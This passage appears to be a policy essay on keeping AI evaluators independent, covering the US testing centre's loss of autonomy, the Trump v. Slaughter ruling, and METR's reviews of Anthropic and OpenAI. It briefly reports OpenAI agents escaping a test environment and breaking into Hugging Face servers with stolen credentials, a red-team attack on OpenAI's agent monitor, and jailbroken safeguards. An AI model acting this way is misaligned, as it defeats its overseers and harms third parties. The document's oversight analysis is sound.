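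*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a different remedy that combines payment with rivalry. Two forecasters answer the same questions, and each receives the difference between her own score and the other's. If both know the same things and report honestly, each expects to receive zero whichever scheme the minister picks, so neither has a reason to steer him toward one. But a forecaster who knew more than her rival about one scheme would still want him to pick that scheme.

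### Paying experts to agree

When the outcome won't be known in time, an employer can score experts' answers against each other. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed one way to do this in 2005. Suppose Maya and Tom separately inspect the same factory. Half of all factories are dirty, and each inspector judges correctly 80 per cent of the time. The chance that Tom finds the factory dirty is 68 per cent if Maya does too, and 32 per cent if she finds it clean. Their employer uses Maya's report to pick one of these two forecasts, then scores it against Tom's report with Brier's rule. If *k* = 100 and Tom reports honestly, an honest report costs Maya about 22 on average and a false one about 35.

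But if both always report "clean", which they can do without visiting the factory, each loses only about 10, so they do better by lying together than by being honest.

Drazen Prelec's method, published in 2004, gives minority opinions a better chance of being rewarded. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how many colleagues will give each answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts expect 25 per cent of their colleagues to call a drug unsafe and 40 per cent do, "unsafe" earns a bonus even though most of them disagree. Prelec assumes that people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who believes the drug is unsafe should therefore expect "unsafe" to be more common than the group predicts, which makes it her best answer.

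Neither method can detect an error that everyone shares. Inspectors who all use the same faulty meter will agree with one another and get paid, and so would economists who had all learned to expect a recovery in productivity.

Skilled forecasters from outside a field can share its errors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists put the chance at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so adjusting the specialists' estimate towards the superforecasters' would have made it less accurate.

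AI systems may offer a cheaper check, since they can answer the same questions every day and have no careers to protect. In October 2025, the best language model the institute had tested had an average Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute expected models to match superforecasters around the end of 2026. But these models learn largely from what people, including experts, have written, so they may agree with an official forecast only because they have picked up the same assumptions.

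## The US government's AI testing centre and the law on independent agencies

Governments now need experts to test AI models. In the United States, this has mainly been the job of a small Commerce Department office, which checks the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer systems or build a biological weapon. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the office to stop publishing its reviews. Later that month, the Supreme Court struck down the main legal protection Congress had used to shield agency heads from presidential control. The office never had that protection, but the ruling limits how much independence Congress could give it now.

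### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the office in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction and called it the AI Safety Institute, according to Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Congress did not set it up by law, so it began without a fixed term for its director, a guaranteed budget or a right to publish.

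The centre also had no power over the companies whose models it tested. Under Biden, leading AI companies agreed voluntarily to share details with it and follow the government's guidelines for testing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the centre test their major new models before release.

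In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to test models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Companies had always been free to ignore the institute's standards, so his complaint would fit a regulator better.

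In a letter, Senator Ted Budd (2026) cites the centre's public reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek from September 2025 and May 2026, and praises the centre for exposing security weaknesses. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so the centre did not need the company's permission to test them, but it needs the maker's cooperation to test an unreleased American model. The centre therefore risks less by publishing a harsh review of a foreign model than of an American one, and the public may get a lopsided picture even if every review is accurate.

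By autumn 2026 the office had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

### A director for four days

In April 2026 the centre hired Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as its director. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

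The Commerce Department gave a milder account, according to Mitchell. It said it had picked someone else while Burns was still going through "onboarding", and an official thanked him for being willing to serve.

It was reasonable to object that Burns would be judging the models of his last employer and its competitors, and might hope to work for one of them again. But many of the people who understand these models best have worked for a company that makes them, so the centre would lose a lot of expertise by refusing to hire them. It could instead have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic. If officials objected to him because Anthropic had defied the president, they were choosing the examiner for his loyalties. It is unclear from public accounts whether that or the conflict of interest mattered more.

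His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In April, though, the Commerce Department had announced him as the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

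A long vacancy weakens an expert body even if no one is dismissed. An acting head lacks even the four-year term held by the commissioner of labour statistics whom Trump fired in 2025, and the White House can replace an acting head by filling the vacancy.

### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for a framework in which companies could voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

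The order gave the leading role to other parts of the government. It directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide which models the process should cover. One of those heads, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), would decide when to share the results with AI developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

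A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report, the centre would probably continue to test models and share its results inside the government.

Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed, but argued that outside researchers build on the centre's published tests and that businesses use them to avoid unsafe models. He asked the two men to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Members of Congress asked more questions in August, but the centre was still not publishing in November.

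Security is a good reason to keep some findings secret. If a model finds a way into the software that runs a power grid, a detailed report could help someone else break in. But the officials could have withheld those details and released a summary, or released results that posed no such danger. A pause that lasts only until an order takes effect is also easier to justify after one month than after five.

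### Closer to the president

In October the website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, around the time Burns left. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

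On 8 November two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, described an informal version of this arrangement. They said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office, although the centre still formally belonged to the Commerce Department. An informal arrangement is harder to check because there may be no written order for Congress or a court to examine.

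Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that access to the president would give it more influence, and perhaps more money. According to ABC News, the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

There is a serious case for giving the centre access to the White House. If the centre finds that a model can help make a biological weapon, someone has to act quickly, and a small office inside a large department may struggle to get the president's attention. In Gujarat, accurate audits reduced pollution partly because the regulator could close factories. A private report to the White House may also be franker about an American company than a public one, because it would not embarrass the company, which the centre relies on for access to its next model.

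But the White House could have had all this without stopping publication, by receiving the full findings first and letting the centre release a shorter version later. The promised benefits are also hard to see, since by November nobody had reported a larger budget or appointed a permanent director.

No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. The former officials described who the centre reports to, and the critics described what they feared would follow. Officials did stop the reports, but an unpublished report can still be accurate. Outsiders could not detect an altered finding, however, because the centre, unlike the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is no longer publishing results that they could examine.

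The centre might not be honest even if the White House left it alone. It depends on companies for access to unreleased models and competes with them for staff, which gives it reasons to be lenient. It also has a reason to exaggerate, because frightening results help it argue for a larger budget. OpenAI called for the centre to be strengthened a week before the pause became public, and may have wanted either trustworthy tests or a lenient examiner. Only back-checks on the same models would show whether the centre's results are biased in either direction.

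### The British institute

Britain's institute also began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the American centre changed its name. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American centre's mandate covers security risks too, but Lutnick added the task of helping American innovation, which gives the centre a reason to go easy on the industry.

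The US centre and the British institute differ more in budget than in mandate. If the US centre's $10 million is about an eighth of the British budget, the British institute has around $80 million a year, so it can pay for more specialists and computing time and relies less on what companies tell it about their own models.

The British institute publishes research and some of its test results, but it decides what to release and how. In May 2024, for example, it published results for five language models that it identified only by colour. It reported that simple tricks could get around the safeguards on all five, without revealing which company had made each model. Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it also prevents customers from using the results to choose a safer product and spares the company with the worst results from embarrassment.

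Car safety regulators can be blunter. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. It can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer. An AI institute can do much the same with a model that is already on sale, but it can test an unreleased model only if the company provides it.

Neither the American nor the British institute has been able to force a company to do that, or to delay a dangerous model's release. The institutes in Japan, Canada and Singapore also test, research and advise without enforcement powers. In the European Union, however, the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models and fine companies that break the rules. Where access is voluntary, a company that dislikes a published result can be slow to provide its next model. This gives the company some of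 the same leverage over the institute that factories in Gujarat had over the auditors they paid, even though the company doesn't pay the institute.

The British institute is not legally insulated either. The government set it up inside a ministry, without its own statute, so it can publish only as long as ministers allow it. A future minister could order a pause like the American one.

### The end of for-cause protection

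For 91 years, American law let Congress give an agency stronger insulation by putting it under a board of several members with for-cause protection. The best-known example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and no more than three could belong to the same party.

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired a conservative commissioner, William Humphrey, because he wanted someone more sympathetic to his policies. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his lost pay. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. Congress then created dozens of agencies on the same model.

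In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct and wrote that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, but on 29 June 2026 six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on accountability. He reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use it act on his behalf. The president answers to voters for what they do and must therefore be able to remove them. Roberts borrowed James Madison's phrase "chain of dependence" to describe the link from the lowest officials to the president and from him to the public. If Congress breaks that chain by limiting removal, voters who dislike what an agency does have nobody to punish.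 The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases itself and sues companies, and Roberts counted all three as uses of executive power.

Roberts also denied that for-cause protection takes politics out of an agency. He argued that agency leaders who no longer fear the president often become more obedient to Congress. In support, he cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice, who dissented from his opinion.

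Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result and added a history of the idea that neutral experts should govern. Humphrey was a poor example of a neutral expert, as a former congressman with close ties to timber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. But Gorsuch also saw a danger in the ruling. Congress had given these agencies power to write rules and decide cases, perhaps only because it thought the president would not control them. The president now controls them and can veto any law that takes the power back.

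### The dissent's answer

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution mentions removal from office only in connection with impeachment and otherwise leaves Congress and the president to settle the question by law. Congress and presidents from both parties had been creating protected commissions since 1887, she argued. Businesses and ordinary people had come to rely on some decisions being based on expertise and law, not only on who won the last election.

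She also argued that an agency's other safeguards depend on for-cause protection. Without it, the president can end a seven-year term at any time. He can also get around a rule that reserves seats for the other party by firing those members and leaving their seats empty, as had happened at the FTC.

Roberts's argument works better for agencies that give orders than for an office that only reports facts. If the FTC bans a business practice, the public should know whom to blame. But voters need the office's facts to judge the president. A president who can silence the people testing AI models also weakens the feedback that elections depend on in Maskin and Tirole's model.

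In her dissent, Sotomayor showed that officials who fear dismissal are less independent, but she did not address the risk that independent officials can still distort their findings, as some central bank economists may have done. Slaughter told NPR, in an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), that independence lets boards decide on the merits and the facts. Someone still has to check whether they do.

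### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The same day, the Court kept for-cause protection for Federal Reserve governors. In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denied. No president before him had tried to remove a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her case continued. It held that the president must give a Federal Reserve governor notice and a chance to respond before dismissing her. The Court did not decide whether the allegation against Cook would justify dismissal, and the president can try again with the proper procedure, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

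The majority relied on the history of two national banks, which Congress created in the country's early decades and kept partly free of presidential control. It also wrote that the appearance of independence matters as well as the reality, because even a suspicion that politicians are manipulating the money supply can do harm. Sotomayor asked why this reasoning should stop at monetary policy.

AI testing could suffer similar harm if companies and foreign governments come to suspect that the White House edits the results. But the exception depends on a historical tradition that AI testing lacks. Congress probably could not solve this by making the Federal Reserve responsible for AI safety. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* reports that the Court said the bank may not take on extra regulatory powers only weakly connected to monetary policy.

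### Protecting a body that only tests and reports

The ruling in *Slaughter* leaves some room for independent expert bodies that give no orders. Roberts wrote that an agency with no executive power does not have to be under the president's control, and that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. He contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", a phrase from a 1976 case. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join the part containing that contrast, so it had five votes instead of six.

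This resembles Lippmann's plan to separate the people who investigate from the people who execute. It is hard to tell where investigation ends, because the Supreme Court declined to define executive power fully. The Court did say that an agency exercises such power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. An office that tests models volunteered by their makers and publishes the results has a good argument that it does not do this. That argument would be much weaker if the office could demand a model, set a pass mark or block a release.

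Congress may therefore have to choose between a testing office that companies cannot refuse and one that the president cannot control. Even an office without power over companies might not be protected from presidential control. Sotomayor's list of agencies that the ruling may affect includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone.

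Congress has several ways to protect a testing office, and each leaves someone with a hold over it.

The testing centre could move to Congress. The Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Budget Office already work for Congress, and the president cannot simply dismiss their heads. A testing office there would be safe from the White House but still vulnerable to Congress, which closed its own science advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995 by cutting off its funding. The office would also need agreements with companies and access to classified information held by the executive branch.

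Congress could keep the testing centre in the executive branch under a board whose members can be fired only for cause, and argue that the board has no executive power because it only tests and reports. No court has ruled on such a board since *Slaughter*. James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, told NPR that there is no such thing as an independent agency, because everything must belong to one of the three branches. A president who shared his view could fire the members and leave them to sue. Slaughter waited 15 months for a final ruling, and if a board's case took that long, its work might be abandoned before it won.

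Congress could place the testing centre outside the government. Roberts noted that Congress has chartered bodies with no executive power, including Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts. The National Academy of Sciences, which wrote the 2009 report on forensic laboratories, also has a charter from Congress. A president could not dismiss the head of a similar body for AI testing. But if the body depended on government contracts, officials could punish it by not renewing them.

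Congress could try to protect the centre's staff from dismissal instead of its director. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers and civil servants. An 1886 ruling allows it to protect some of them, but lawyers may now argue that the president's power to dismiss officials extends to them too. Ordinary civil service rules make it hard to dismiss a scientist over an unwelcome result, but they do not cover jobs that influence policy. Gorsuch notes that the administration moved tens of thousands more positions into that category in 2026. Even if a scientist is protected, her director can refuse to release her honest report.

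Congress can still require by law that the Senate approve an agency's head, that a minimum number of members attend meetings, or that decisions pass by a majority large enough to need votes from both parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies must do their work. But these requirements may make an agency act slowly or not at all. If the Senate refused to confirm new members, for example, a board might have too few people to approve a report.

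The most useful procedure for an AI testing office would be a duty to publish. A law could require the office to release a summary of every test within, say, 90 days, send any classified details to committees of Congress, and record every change that officials outside the office request. The president could still dismiss the director, but the next director would have the same duty. Such a law would have barred officials from ordering the pause of June 2026.

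But presidents do not always follow procedures. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, an official who looks for waste and misconduct inside a federal agency. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving that notice. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. A duty to publish might work better, because a court can order an agency to release a document without forcing the president to work with someone he has fired.

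**Congress could also fund a second laboratory** to repeat some of the office's tests on the same models, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The British institute already has the skills, and in 2024 it tested models jointly with its American counterpart. Its results would be a useful check only if it tested separately and could publish without American consent. The White House has no power over the institute's staff, but companies could still refuse it access, and British ministers might prefer not to embarrass an ally.

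## Private evaluators and auditors of AI companies

A private evaluator does not answer to the White House, but it can examine an AI company only if the company gives it access. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators lasting access of the kind their employees have. By December six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors.

### What evaluators need from the company

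Evaluators mostly test models, for example by trying to get one to help with a cyberattack. Auditors mostly check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether it follows its own rules. Many organisations do both.

Anyone can pay to use a released model and try to make it misbehave, without asking the developer's permission. But outsiders need access to a company's records and staff to find out what an unreleased model can do, or what the company left out of its safety report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers usually grant this access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what is published.

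In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that an independent evaluator needs freedom to choose its methods and report its findings, the means to run and repeat its tests, and enough security to keep operating. An evaluator may have that freedom but lack the means or the security. They looked at 12 African evaluation projects and found that teams who designed the tests but did not control the computing and model access had partial independence at most. This result follows partly from their definition, which counts reliance on a provider as a loss of independence. It is still a useful warning about free computing, which a provider can withdraw.

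The best-known outside evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it acknowledges that these companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter the use of their models. A company could deny METR access but would struggle to cut off its funding, because METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

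### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If models help to build their successors, new models could arrive faster than anyone can test them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

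METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team was not unanimous.

Part of the evidence came from an index that combines many benchmark tests into one score. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their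 own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Brinsa adds that an experiment that is quicker to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

The estimate relies heavily on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely. But METR did not run those models; Brinsa reports that it neither asked for nor received access to them and worked from records and interviews instead. The engineers who checked Gujarat's auditors measured the same chimneys again, whereas METR read the company's own measurements. METR had warned in 2025, after an earlier review of Anthropic, that its methods would not withstand a developer who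 tried to game them.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

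In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

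The public sentence was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the estimates are far too uncertain for a difference of 0.03 to be meaningful, and a reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was further from its threshold than its own figures suggested. A company could choose such wording to reassure people, or in good faith if, like Anthropic, it suspected its estimate was too high.

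In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, judged in a personal post that Anthropic had crossed it. The answer depends partly on whether the rule counts only AI's share of the acceleration, which METR guessed was about 80 per cent. If the pace of progress had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is below the threshold.

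In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's review may have hastened that statement, but the earlier filing suggests that the company was already moving toward that conclusion.

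METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May, writing that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. It objected that a staff survey had a small sample and poorly chosen questions. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR far more access that summer. This is good evidence that an evaluator can publish an unwelcome verdict and still be given access, but it does not rule out that METR softened or dropped other criticisms to keep that access.

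### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed the company to remove any non-public information from METR's text. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what might slow the research down, and forecasts. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement more than they should.

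Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

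The reason for the redactions is serious. If an estimate is detailed enough for outsiders to verify the speed-up, rivals may also learn from it which methods worked. If the worry is that AI is advancing too fast, publishing those methods could make the problem worse. But Anthropic alone decided which details were too sensitive, at a time when it was about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions protected real secrets rather than sparing the company awkward questions.

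METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, an important safeguard because it shows readers where the gaps are. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting to get the assessment at all, and he backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version. Less drastically, a contract could let a second evaluator read the unredacted text and publish whether it agrees, or require the company to release the details after a year or two, when they would be less useful to a competitor.

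METR also disclosed some weaknesses in the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic had no unwelcome result to suppress, but it could still decide which questions METR answered. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies.

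In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

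The objection that a company can revoke evaluators' access is the hardest to answer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced what it called employee-like access for a METR team and wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic gave the six METR employees company equipment and workspace, and kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Relying on that equipment and workspace makes the evaluators operationally dependent on Anthropic.

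METR could also be biased towards alarm. Donors fund it to study dangerous AI, and a frightening result makes that work look more urgent. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, so they are less likely to have simply found what they were looking for. Anthropic's preferred answer is also unclear. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that the industry must slow down. Rapid progress supported his argument and might also appeal to investors. Agreement between METR and Anthropic is therefore poor evidence that either was flattering the other.

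### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator who relies on interviews needs employees who are willing to talk. In October, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what employees can safely say.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August.

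On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

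The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

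Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a genuine rule while doing safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI did not say publicly which information the three had mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was. The company may have had good reason to withhold this, since describing a leak can make it worse.

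A rule that allowed dismissal only for misconduct would not have settled the matter, because OpenAI says there was misconduct. Someone outside its management would have had to read the messages and decide whether there was. A written agreement, made in advance, on what employees may tell an evaluator would also have helped.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Even if OpenAI's decision was entirely fair, an employee who does not know exactly what Korbak did wrong has a reason to tell METR less. An evaluator would have trouble noticing this, because employees who decide to share less seldom say so.

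OpenAI did not stop METR from publishing criticism. On 22 October METR described a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected live systems, but METR had not verified the fixes. Bot Mutiny notes that the exercise covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it offers little evidence about how freely staff spoke after the dismissals.

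### Six companies and a deadline

President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that six of the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

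The companies' commitments are voluntary, and each company hires its own auditor. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company could therefore sign a contract that sets the scope of its audit before the standards exist. The contract could include a clause that widens the audit once they do.

Four weeks is also a short time to find a qualified auditor with no ties to the client. Anthropic had a head start because it was already working with METR, the consulting firm Accenture, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. It was also in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Her advice is sensible, though Hugging Face may get some of the work.

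Outside scrutiny that starts without legal force can later become binding. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that banking supervision began as an agreement among the supervised banks and later became law. They want more than today's outside evaluators can do, which is examine and warn. They propose a supervisor with the authority to stop a dangerous project, and want companies to publish how often a challenge changed a decision. If audits never change anything, the company might be careful, or it might be ignoring its auditors.

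### Rules for a trustworthy audit

In 2025 Conrad Stosz, of the evaluator Transluce, and his colleagues set out minimum conditions for a credible independent evaluation in a standard called AEF-1. As Adan and colleagues describe the standard, the evaluator must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally should see the model's internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to follow up surprising results, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and how it presents its findings, and it must be open about its methods.

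The AEF-1 standard helps readers judge whether to trust a particular evaluation. METR's work at Anthropic would get a mixed result, because METR controlled its methods and conclusions but Anthropic dropped one line of inquiry and decided how much of the evidence METR could present. Adan and colleagues note that the standard does not address which evaluators get access.

Brundage and colleagues propose a wider system in which auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its protection against theft and how it makes safety decisions. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels, so that readers know how much the auditor took on trust. The first level matches best practice as of January 2026. The second, which they want leading companies to reach soon, requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's word. At the fourth,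 an auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Nobody yet knows how to do an audit at the third or fourth level.

The proposal would also make audit findings expire. A model can change within days of an assessment, so each finding should list the assumptions behind it and lapse when one of them no longer holds. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but could not change its conclusions. The public might get only a summary, while directors, executives and in some cases regulators would see the full text.

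To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. These would reduce the conflict of interest that came up when the government's testing centre hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. If METR's team member had accepted Anthropic's offer, a cooling-off period would have delayed the move.

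The proposal's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, which test or certify products or AI systems, and from the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI. Wider auditing would bring such organisations more work or influence. The paper states that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it, and its arguments don't depend on who made them. Still, readers should treat its call for rapid growth in auditing as coming partly from the industry that would benefit.

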